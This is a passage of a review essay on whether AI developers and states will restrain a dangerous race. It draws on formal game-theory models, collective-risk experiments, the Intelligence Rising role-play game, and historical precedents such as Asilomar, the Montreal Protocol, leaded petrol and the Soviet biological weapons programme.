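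As in the simple game, low danger makes the firms race and high danger makes racing unstable, while both racing and slowing down can be stable in between. Let g be the speed of safety research as a share of the fastest speed at which firms can develop AI. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capabilities, and β the rate at which they shrink with its rival's. If λ measures the danger of racing, then:

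- Permanent restraint is impossible if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β).
- Both racing and restraint are stable if λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.
- Restraint is stable and unconditional racing is not if λ is above (1 − g)α.

Suppose α is 2 and β is 1. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed of AI development, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If it moves at 90% of that speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes firms more willing to slow down, because they give up less growth by keeping pace with it.

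The model also provides an argument against waiting, because firms may no longer want to pause by the time the danger is greatest. Two level firms that are only a little ahead of safety research can agree to pause until it catches up. But if they are far ahead of it, the pause would have to be long, and the systems they had already built would remain dangerous throughout, so beyond a certain point both firms prefer to keep racing.

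This result depends on Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that a disaster costs the firms only their future profits. They point out that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to society. A government that also counted the deaths could still have good reason to order a pause that neither firm wanted. This is a reason to prefer regulation to voluntary restraint, but not to delay regulation.

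Firms also find it harder to hold back if they can't see what their rivals are doing. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a company that breaks an agreement could build a lead in secret. In the middle range of danger, the firms can keep holding back only if this period of secrecy is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten it by letting independent evaluators track their internal research.

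Whether firms stop racing also depends on how much they trust each other, as *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows in a formal model. The paper opens with a January 2026 discussion in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that he would prefer every company to pause, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In the model, each firm fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. If this fear is strong enough, disaster is certain in every equilibrium (a stable combination of strategies). With moderate trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

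In the simple game, the complacent developer would look exactly like a rival that never stops. Announcing that it took the danger seriously would not be enough to reassure the others, because a company that intended to carry on could say the same thing.

Better monitoring can backfire in this model. If a firm will find out quickly when its rival stops, it may prefer to let the rival stop first. At moderate levels of trust, modestly faster detection can therefore prevent an early stop, although fast enough detection makes one possible again. This is a good reason for governments to make the firms stop together.

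### Races between countries

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a similar approach to model two states racing to build superintelligence. They assume a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing and, unlike Armstrong and colleagues, allow a catastrophe to be much worse than losing the race.

In one formal model of an AI race between states, each state will pause out of self-interest if states think a catastrophe would be bad enough. If they fear it less, the outcome depends on how close the race is. Two evenly matched states are the most likely to race, because a little haste could decide the winner. If one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause, but this would do little to stop the other, which may carry on in the hope of overtaking it.

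Roussel and colleagues use these results to argue that a moratorium is becoming more realistic as people become more afraid of AI. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but readers can check the mathematics themselves. The argument is more doubtful where it moves from public concern to the beliefs of the few people who decide whether a state races.

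The model also suggests that waiting for certainty could make states less willing to pause. They are more willing when they are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, because neither can count on winning. A dramatic demonstration of AI's power could encourage restraint by making states more frightened of it, but it could also weaken restraint by making them more confident that they can win the race.

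*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides can have an interest in keeping this bargain without outside enforcement. But when technological leadership is very valuable, the bargain works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

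### How safety improvements and rules can backfire

Making AI safer can lead developers to take more risks. In the simple game with L at 1,000, suppose two careful developers believe that hurrying carries a 5% risk of disaster. Neither wants to hurry. If safety research then reduces the risk to 3%, hurrying becomes worthwhile, so both hurry and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 3%.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find the same effect in a longer race. In their model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous military technology. At each stage they can wait, use a weaker version that they understand well, or use the most powerful version they can build. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always use the most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is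 behind can hold back. Above 20%, the leader can hold back too, so the race as a whole can become safer when the technology becomes more dangerous.

Safety research is still useful, because once a technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce the overall danger. Stafford and colleagues focus on the safest equilibrium, whereas real rivals might end up in a worse one. But the result means a partial technical fix may weaken the fear that was keeping developers careful.

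Some models give regulators reason to worry about the number of companies developing AI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. This suggests that mergers could make AI safer, which would put safety regulators at odds with competition regulators.

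Competition can also improve safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. Competition generally leads those businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The supplier may still spend too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of making its model safer. The analysis covers harms such as misinformation and malicious use but doesn't include a race for a single huge prize, so it applies more to everyday AI products than to superintelligence.

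Rules can also do harm when the danger is small. *To regulate or not* (2019), by Han and colleagues, models a race with many rounds. Careful developers spend more and move more slowly than careless ones, who risk a setback. If a setback is unlikely and speed is valuable, forcing everyone to be careful mainly delays a useful technology. If a setback is likely or severe, a rule can prevent developers from winning by being reckless.

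A regulator would therefore need to know how dangerous carelessness is and how long the race will last. But in the basic version of this model, the setback harms only the careless developer. A catastrophe would harm everyone else too, which gives governments a much stronger reason to intervene.

### Learning before it is too late

Delay can be worthwhile even if a new technology will probably do more good than harm. Suppose a technology would bring benefits of 10 this year and 10 next year, but has a 10% chance of also causing damage of 150 next year. Society will know by the end of this year whether the damage will occur.

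If society can't undo the decision, adopting the technology now is worth 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 150 = 5 on average. Waiting a year is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because society will then adopt the technology only if it proves harmless. If society could withdraw the technology in time to prevent the damage, adopting it now would be worth 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. So waiting is better here only because the damage is irreversible.

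*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) develops this idea in a model of the whole economy. It finds that society should adopt a risky technology gradually, usually starting slowly and speeding up as it learns more. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, faster progress should make adoption slower. For instance, if next year's benefit and possible damage both double in the example above, adopting now is worth 10 + 20 − 30 = 0, while waiting is worth 18.

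Under the late-response claim, society instead adopts AI quickly and slows down once the danger becomes clear. This would be sensible if people could reverse the early decisions or could learn about the danger only by using AI widely. It is doubtful that they could reverse those decisions for the most dangerous systems. The need to learn from use is a reason to start with small trials, which gradual adoption allows.

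In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated companies adopt a new technology too quickly because they don't pay for all the damage it causes. Their example is AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. They find that applying the same rule to every sector helps but generally isn't enough, since some uses are riskier than others.

Early rules can also discourage invention. Gans (2024) cites a study of implants which found that patents fell by 35% once there was a risk that product liability would be extended. If AI turns out to be harmless, society will have given up useful inventions for nothing. Governments can use the models to compare that loss with the danger, but not to estimate how large either is.

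### When one actor is enough

Careless actors can cause a disaster even if nobody is competing for a prize. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Each can take an action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each decides independently whether it would do more good than harm. The action happens more often than it should, because only the most optimistic member has to go ahead.

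If each of n actors has an independent chance p of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If ten actors each have an independent 10% chance of taking an action, the chance that at least one takes it is about 65%. If a majority had to agree first, the chance would fall to about 0.015%. Bostrom and colleagues therefore recommend a principle of conformity, under which individuals give more weight to what the rest of the group thinks.

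The curse is weaker if the actors make the same mistakes. If all ten rely on the same flawed test, they may all go ahead or all hold back, and the group's chance of a mistake stays close to 10%. Actors who know about the curse can also correct for it, as *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out. Ten actors could keep the group's chance at 10% if each reduced its own to about 1%. But an actor who has never heard of the curse, or thinks the others are too timid, won't correct for it.

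A principle of conformity could also prevent good actions that only a few people recognise as good. According to *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support the principle. The case for conformity is stronger for irreversible actions, such as releasing a dangerous open-weight model, because a group that turns out to have been too cautious can still release the model later.

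The formula also shows why a rule has to reach the least careful developers. Suppose a law restrains eight of the ten developers. If the other two are typical, the chance that someone goes ahead falls from 65% to 19%. But if those two are reckless and each has a 40% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is still 64%.

### Assumptions that drive the results

Most of these models assume that the winner of the race takes everything. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, points out that advanced AI may instead support several competing products. If the winner in the simple game gets 60 and the loser gets 40, unless there is a disaster, a developer never gains by hurrying against a careful rival, even if L is zero. "All hurry" is then stable only if L is below 260, instead of 1,500.

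Whether rivals can restrain themselves depends heavily on what they think they are competing for. Companies have little reason to risk a disaster if they expect to share a growing market, but much more if they expect the first superintelligence to give its owner permanent control over everyone else.

This also affects how developers would respond to a warning shot. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that a disaster short of extinction wouldn't slow the race to AGI, because the winner would still take everything. In the simple game, that is right if the developers are already hurrying and L stays below 1,500. But the prediction ignores that the disaster could lead governments to impose penalties or divide the prize, and either could make the developers stop hurrying.

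In the same model, two identical players race, and the speed of safety research is fixed in advance. Real races have more players, and governments can pay for more safety research. Several of the other models rest on similar assumptions and build on one another, so their agreement that competition can reduce safety is weaker evidence than agreement among as many independent models would be.

Many models also assume that everyone knows how quickly the danger rises. Real developers don't, and in the economist Scott Barrett's theory of treaties, cooperation can break down when nobody knows how much danger leads to disaster. The models also leave out users who might abandon a company after a scandal and employees who might refuse to build a system they think is dangerous. Both could make companies more careful than the models predict, but only if people outside management learn about the danger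 in time.

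## Experiments on groups facing a shared danger

Formal models predict what competitors will do if each pursues its own interests, and experiments test whether people behave that way. In the experiments closest to the late-response claim, group members have to pay to prevent a disaster that would hurt all of them. Researchers designed most of these games with climate change in mind, but AI developers face a similar problem, since they all want to prevent a disaster and would each prefer that others make the necessary sacrifices.

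Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) introduced the standard version of the experiment in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Each group had six players, who received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing all of it. The risk was 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the group, and the players knew which applied to them.

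Each player's fair share of the €120 is €20, and paying it leaves them with €20. If nobody pays, each player can expect to keep €36 when the risk is 10%, €20 when it is 50% and €4 when it is 90%, so paying is clearly worthwhile only at 90%. Groups facing the lower risks generally missed the target. Even at 90%, only about half of the groups reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that used the same game.

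Groups were more likely to protect themselves when the danger was greater, as the late-response claim predicts. But half of the groups facing a 90% risk of disaster failed to prevent it, even though every player knew the risk and exactly how much prevention would cost.

### Inequality and promises

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, ran a version with 240 students in groups of six and a 50% risk. The computer made the payments for the first three rounds. It took €2 a round from everyone in some groups, and in others it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, so half the group started the fourth round with €28 and half with €40. Some groups could also announce, twice during the game, how much they planned to pay, but these announcements were not binding.

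| Groups that reached the target | Without promises | With promises |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Half of the equal groups succeeded without promises, which is better than Milinski's groups generally did at the same risk, probably because the computer had already put €36 into the fund. After that, a player could expect to end with €20 if everyone paid a fair share and €17 if everyone stopped paying, so continuing to pay was slightly better.

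Inequality removed this incentive for the poorer players. If everyone paid €2 in each remaining round, a rich player would end with €26 and a poor one with €14. If everyone stopped paying, the rich player could expect €20 and the poor one €14. The poor therefore gained nothing on average by contributing equally, and the group needed the rich to pay more. In the fourth round, rich players paid an average of €3.17 in groups that succeeded and €2.06 in groups that failed. When Tavoni and colleagues asked afterwards whether the rich should pay more, 90% of the poor players and 62% of the rich ones agreed.

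AI developers could have the same argument. If every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead, so the companies behind it may want something in return for slowing down. One option is the bargain in "The IAEA Solution", in which the leading state shares discoveries with a state that holds back.

The results for promises are good news for voluntary agreements such as the one AI companies made in Seoul. Across both kinds of group, 13 of 20 succeeded with promises and 7 of 20 without. But each version had only ten groups, so even the rise from two successes to six could be chance. The players could also see after every round what everyone had paid, whereas an AI company can break a promise in secret. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports an experiment in which communication helped groups overall but did not sway determined free riders.

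### Why it matters where disaster begins

All these players knew that €120 would keep them safe. Nobody knows how capable an AI system can become before it is catastrophically dangerous, and governments and developers disagree about where to set danger thresholds. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), which sets out Scott Barrett's theory of treaties, argues that each player has a strong reason to do its share if everyone knows where disaster begins and the others do theirs, but is tempted to do a little less if nobody knows.

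*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) describes an experiment in which ten players each receive €31, including €11 for buying chips. Each player can buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought earns each member of the group €0.05. If the group's total number of chips falls below a threshold, each player loses €15.

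Suppose the threshold is exactly 150 and everyone buys ten cheap chips and five expensive ones. A player who bought one expensive chip fewer would save €1 and give up €0.05 in earnings, a gain of €0.95. But the group would then have only 149 chips and that player would lose €15, so nobody gains by cutting back. It is also stable for everyone to buy nothing, because no player can reach 150 alone. The players therefore have a coordination problem, like the two developers who each do best by copying the other.

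If the threshold could instead be anywhere between 100 and 200, the group is safe when everyone buys all 20 chips. A player who buys one fewer expensive chip still gains €0.95, but the risk of disaster rises by only one percentage point, which costs that player €0.15 on average, so all ten players now have a reason to cut back.

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which the group as a whole loses. An expensive chip costs its buyer €1, but it brings the ten players a combined €0.50 in earnings and saves them a combined €1.50 in expected losses.

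If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of *w* chips, each missing chip costs a player 15/*w* euros on average. Buying the last expensive chip is worthwhile only if

15/*w* ≥ 0.95,

which means that the range can be no wider than about 15.8 chips.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction on 500 students, with ten groups in each version. The players first promised how many chips they would buy and then bought them.

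| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who kept their promises |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version bought enough chips to have at least a 30% chance of escape. In the three versions with wider ranges, only one of thirty groups had any chance of escape, and its chance was 7%. The theory predicts that players in those versions will buy no chips, but they still bought some, partly because the cheaper kind cost so little.

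Uncertainty about the size of the disaster harms cooperation much less than uncertainty about the threshold. If the threshold is exactly 150 but nobody knows whether missing it will cost €10 or €20, a player who contributes less still risks losing at least €10 to gain €0.95. In an earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups cooperated well when they were unsure how bad the disaster would be, but that cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where it would begin.

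This is a serious problem for the late-response claim. After a warning shot, every developer might believe that AI could cause a catastrophe but not know which system would cause it. Each could then still think that one more improvement was probably safe.

The theory also gives some grounds for optimism, because it predicts that people will hold back under more uncertainty when the disaster is worse. If players stood to lose €150 instead of €15, they would cooperate with a range of up to about 158 chips, so even a range of 100 to 200 would be narrow enough. Developers who thought that a mistake would kill them might therefore stop well short of the danger. But if each step forward were also worth ten times as much, the acceptable range would shrink back to 15.8 chips, because cooperation depends, as in the formal models, on how bad the disaster is compared with the prize.

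Better science can narrow the range, but perhaps not by enough. According to the news organisation Climate Central, Barrett thinks scientists will never reduce uncertainty about climate thresholds to nearly zero. He and Dannenberg recommend penalties instead, such as the trade restrictions in the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In the 100–200 version, a fine of more than €0.80 for each chip a player fails to buy would outweigh the gain from buying fewer when everyone else buys all 20.

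A government could do something similar with AI by setting a precise legal limit and punishing anyone who crosses it, even if nobody knows exactly where the danger starts. This is one of the better arguments for expecting strict regulation to work where voluntary restraint fails. The government would have to be willing to set the limit before anyone can prove it is in the right place, and able to tell who has crossed it.

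### A warning halfway through

The players in Barrett and Dannenberg's game bought their chips all at once and received no new information. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) came closer to testing the late-response claim. In its experiment, some groups received a clearer warning halfway through.

In one experiment, 240 people from an Australian university played in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could pay up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If a group's total payments fell short of a threshold, everyone in it lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of these uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

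| What the group knew | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 halfway | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 halfway | 70% |

A precise warning made people pay more, even though it came late. Payments rose sharply in the sixth round, and over the second half of the game they were clearly higher than in groups that received no warning. The success rate also rose, from 30% to 70%, but with only ten groups in each version, that could be chance. Only two of the ten groups that received the precise warning paid the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, a fair share of $22 per player.

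These groups had also been paying from the start. Six players can pay at most $120 in five rounds, so a group that paid nothing before the warning could no longer have guaranteed its safety. Whether a late response works therefore depends partly on what people did before the warning. Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an experiment by Milinski and others in which a smaller target halfway through the game modestly improved a group's chances of reaching the final target. Early AI rules might help in the same way, even if they were too weak to contain AI by themselves.

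The warning in this game had advantages that a real one may lack. It came from the people running the experiment, so nobody had a reason to doubt it, and every player received it at the same moment.

### Which results hold up

The best supported of these findings is that groups pay less when the threshold is uncertain. Hurlstone and colleagues based two versions of their experiment on an earlier one by Dannenberg and others, where groups paid an average of €121 when they knew the threshold and €101 when they didn't. Hurlstone's Australian groups paid $119 and $101.

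How much uncertainty people can tolerate varies between games. Most groups did well when the range was $108 to $132, which is 10% either side of the midpoint. Every group failed in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, although its range of 140 to 160 chips was only about 7% either side. The payoffs differed, and the Australian players could watch one another over ten rounds, so there is no reason to expect a particular width, such as 10%, to apply to AI.

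Students with €40 are also in a very different position from the head of a company or a state. None of the players had shareholders or voters to answer to, and none could die. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, tried a version with six "countries", but each consisted of three players. According to the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?*, Milinski accepts that real negotiations are much more complex but thinks that the games capture the basic interaction and that dismissing them could be a huge mistake.

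Nobody in these games could punish a player who refused to pay, so the results may underestimate what a government could achieve. But the games make the problem look easier than it is in one respect, because generous players could make up for a selfish one by paying more. If one AI developer builds a catastrophic system, its rivals can't make the world safe by being extra careful with theirs.

### A race between two companies

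In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had about 340 people recruited online play in pairs, each as a company racing to develop a technology. In every round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in front won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize.

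A winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk, set at 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had made that choice. Players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%.

Players chose unsafe development more than half the time, even though the maximum risk was 90%. As in the simple two-developer game, both players would be better off if both were safe, but each was tempted to get slightly ahead. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who were always safe would get 59 points each, while two who were always unsafe could expect about 7 each. But a player who chose unsafe development in a single round against an always-safe rival could win the whole prize at a risk of only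 10%, for an expected score of about 99 points.

The results supported neither of the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test. They had expected people to act more safely at 90% than at 60%, and a person's general attitude to risk to affect their choices in the race. They added the 10% version later and then looked for other patterns.

In one of these later analyses, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This fits the idea that one careless developer makes others careless. But in the type of analysis the researchers had planned beforehand, the link was weaker and could have been due to chance. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people take risks, is also mixed, because the result depends on which other factors the analysis includes.

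The setback in this race hurt only the company that took the risk, so the experiment is about competitive pressure and provides little evidence about fear of a shared disaster. In a real AI race, much of the harm would fall on other people, which gives a developer less reason to be careful than these players had. On the other hand, people may be less willing to risk their lives than to risk £2 in a game.

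### Governments and companies in a role-play

Role-playing games can include governments, laws and spies, which laboratory games usually leave out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. In the standard version, two teams play governments, such as the United States and China, and two play technology companies.

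Each turn, a team chooses which AI research to pursue and takes up to two other actions, such as passing a law or hacking a rival. It can keep its choices secret. A facilitator decides the outcome. If a team builds the most advanced kind of AI, a roll of the dice usually determines whether it is safe.

When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. They told governments that safety was important but often gave it low priority themselves. Governments mostly reacted to problems caused by the previous generation of AI while the companies were building the next one. Sometimes a government took strong action early and then turned to other matters.

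The United States and China often started negotiating too late, near the end of the game, when one side was about to build very advanced AI, and they usually failed to find terms that satisfied both. Even when they reached a hasty agreement, somebody often broke it, and the game could end in cyberattacks or war. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI until the safety research is complete, then continues in secret. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over years and agreed on strong ways to check that everyone was keeping the agreement.

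The game provides some evidence against the late-response claim, since the players often agreed that AI was dangerous and still acted too slowly. But the rules partly produced this result, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. The players could have acted early, so their failure to do so is still informative, but the designers chose how fast AI overtook them.

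The evidence also depends heavily on three people who helped design the game, ran the sessions, decided what the players' actions led to and co-wrote the paper. They had completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 sessions, so many of the findings rely on their memories. They acknowledge these weaknesses.

The players were also unusual, in that at least 39 sessions included people who worked on AI or AI governance or were training to do so. Their knowledge made the game more realistic, but many came from circles already worried about AI. They may have raced because they expected real companies to race. They may also have taken more risks than real leaders would, since the worst outcome was losing a game.

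Intelligence Rising is therefore more useful for finding ways an agreement could fail than for estimating how likely failure is. One such way is secret defection, which could defeat a treaty even if every government thought AI was dangerous. To find out how much verification would help, researchers would need to run otherwise identical sessions with and without inspectors, as Barrett and Dannenberg did when they compared known and unknown thresholds.

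## What earlier dangerous technologies and disasters led to

The players in these experiments stood to lose only a few euros or a game. Governments and companies have faced real dangers from new technologies, and their record includes evidence for both sides. Biologists halted risky genetic experiments before anyone came to harm, and governments agreed to protect the ozone layer. But oil companies sold leaded petrol for almost a century, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing a treaty banning such weapons.

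### Genetic engineering

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, making what they called recombinant DNA. Yi (2025) writes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, planned an experiment that raised the first alarm and led to a 1973 conference on the risks. That summer, according to Time's *Doomsday*, about 140 molecular biologists at a private meeting heard that it was becoming possible to combine any two kinds of DNA.

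In 1974 some leading researchers published a letter asking their colleagues to stop two kinds of DNA experiment. *Trust in Science* explains that one kind put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into DNA that could copy itself, and the other joined self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. The halt lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that they agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the research under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, issued those guidelines in July 1976.

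Asilomar is the most encouraging case, because the scientists held back before anyone had been harmed. Conditions were also unusually favourable. Few people could do the experiments, most of them knew one another, and many depended on public money, so the NIH could enforce its rules by withholding grants. The restraint extended to other countries too. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how a European scientific organisation helped to produce guidelines in both Europe and America. Private companies were not bound by the rules at first, but according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*, later rules from two American regulators made them comply.

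Biologists also gave up little by holding back. The halt lasted less than a year and delayed certain experiments without forbidding the technology. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the halt, so people already expected to make money from it, but nobody had invested billions. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, one principle agreed at Asilomar was that precautions should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The NIH relaxed many of the precautions as the research came to look safer. The episode therefore doesn't show whether biologists would have kept holding back if the work had proved both dangerous and profitable.

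### Thalidomide

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In November 1961 a doctor linked it to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew it that month. The drug had harmed more than 10,000 babies. In October 1962, eleven months later, the US Congress required companies to prove that a new drug works and to get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. Until then, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object in time.

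Much of the work behind the new drug law came before the thalidomide disaster, although the law looks like a case of strict regulation arriving once a danger was clear. Since 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people, American companies had had to submit evidence that new drugs were safe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept thalidomide off the American market because she found the safety evidence too weak. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because he thought its prices were too high. The disaster won his stalled bill the votes it needed. The law's best-known requirement, proof that a drug works, had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative.

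West Germany had far more thalidomide victims than the United States, but it didn't pass a comparable licensing law until 1976. So the scale of the harm can't explain why the Americans acted so fast, but they already had an agency, a bill and a senator ready to push it.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but manufacturers disputed the science and other uses grew. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about a third. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs were causing this loss. The protocol came into force in January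 1989.

The first version of the Montreal Protocol only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs over about a decade. Governments then tightened it repeatedly until it became a ban. This supports the optimists' expectation that regulators will start with weak rules and strengthen them as they learn more.

The treaty also changed what each country could gain by staying out. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, which is the kind of penalty Barrett and Dannenberg recommend. From 1990, richer countries paid poorer ones to switch. Large chemical companies could make money from substitutes, so a ban was less of a threat to them. Eventually every country joined. When somebody began producing a banned CFC again in the 2010s, scientists detected it in the air and traced much of it to eastern China, after which emissions fell.

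Of all the cases, the ozone treaty comes closest to what Pichai describes, because ozone loss endangered everyone and nearly everyone acted on it. But a response that came fifteen years after the first warning could still work because ozone loss was gradual and could be reversed over decades. Scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition in the 2060s.

### Lead in petrol

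In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. In October 1924 five workers at a plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, some after violent delirium, and several cities and states banned the new fuel. The US Surgeon General called a conference in 1925. His committee reported the next year that it had no good grounds for prohibiting leaded petrol, and the companies went back to selling it.

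The workers' deaths were an early and public warning, but because the workers had breathed in large amounts of lead, officials could treat the deaths as a matter of factory safety rather than a danger to the public. Motorists and children took in much smaller amounts over many years, which harmed them in ways no one could see. For decades, most of the research came from scientists paid by the industry, who argued that the lead in people's blood was natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that it was far above natural levels.

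In 1973, US regulators ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were about to install to reduce other pollution. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

People drew a narrow lesson from the deaths caused by leaded petrol. That is worrying for AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares fear people would do the same after an early AI disaster. Leaded petrol also shows what happens when critics have to prove harm before anyone will restrict a product, and the company that sells it holds most of the evidence.

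### Nuclear and biological weapons

The danger of nuclear weapons was clear after August 1945. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly used its first resolution to set up a commission to deal with them. That June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear activity, inspect every country and punish violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to disarm first. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

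Strict regulation of nuclear weapons didn't follow, even though warning and agreement about the danger were about as strong as they could be. Each side could see that an arms race was dangerous, but the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs, and the United States would have had to give up those bombs and trust the inspectors. This is the coordination problem of the simple race game, made harder because one side already had the weapon.

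The later record is better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since March 1970, is part of the reason, as are American promises to defend allies that might otherwise have built bombs. The treaty offered countries help with civilian nuclear power if they accepted inspections, much like the bargain in "The IAEA Solution". But it did much less to restrain the countries that already had bombs, and the world's stockpile kept growing, to about 70,000 warheads in 1986. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

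Biological weapons show how a rule can fail even when almost everybody accepts it. In 1925 governments promised not to use such weapons in war, but they did not promise to stop making them. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference, banned them altogether. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that individual scientists organised the conference, while states organised the treaty.

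The Biological Weapons Convention provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of its main sponsors, expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. A senior Soviet scientist who defected in 1989 revealed the scale of the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

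The Soviet government secretly continued its biological weapons programme for well over a decade, despite signing a treaty and despite an accident that killed dozens of people. It did this even though the weapon could have infected its own citizens. There is therefore a real precedent for the players in the Intelligence Rising games who signed a treaty and broke it in secret, though their behaviour may have seemed too cynical.

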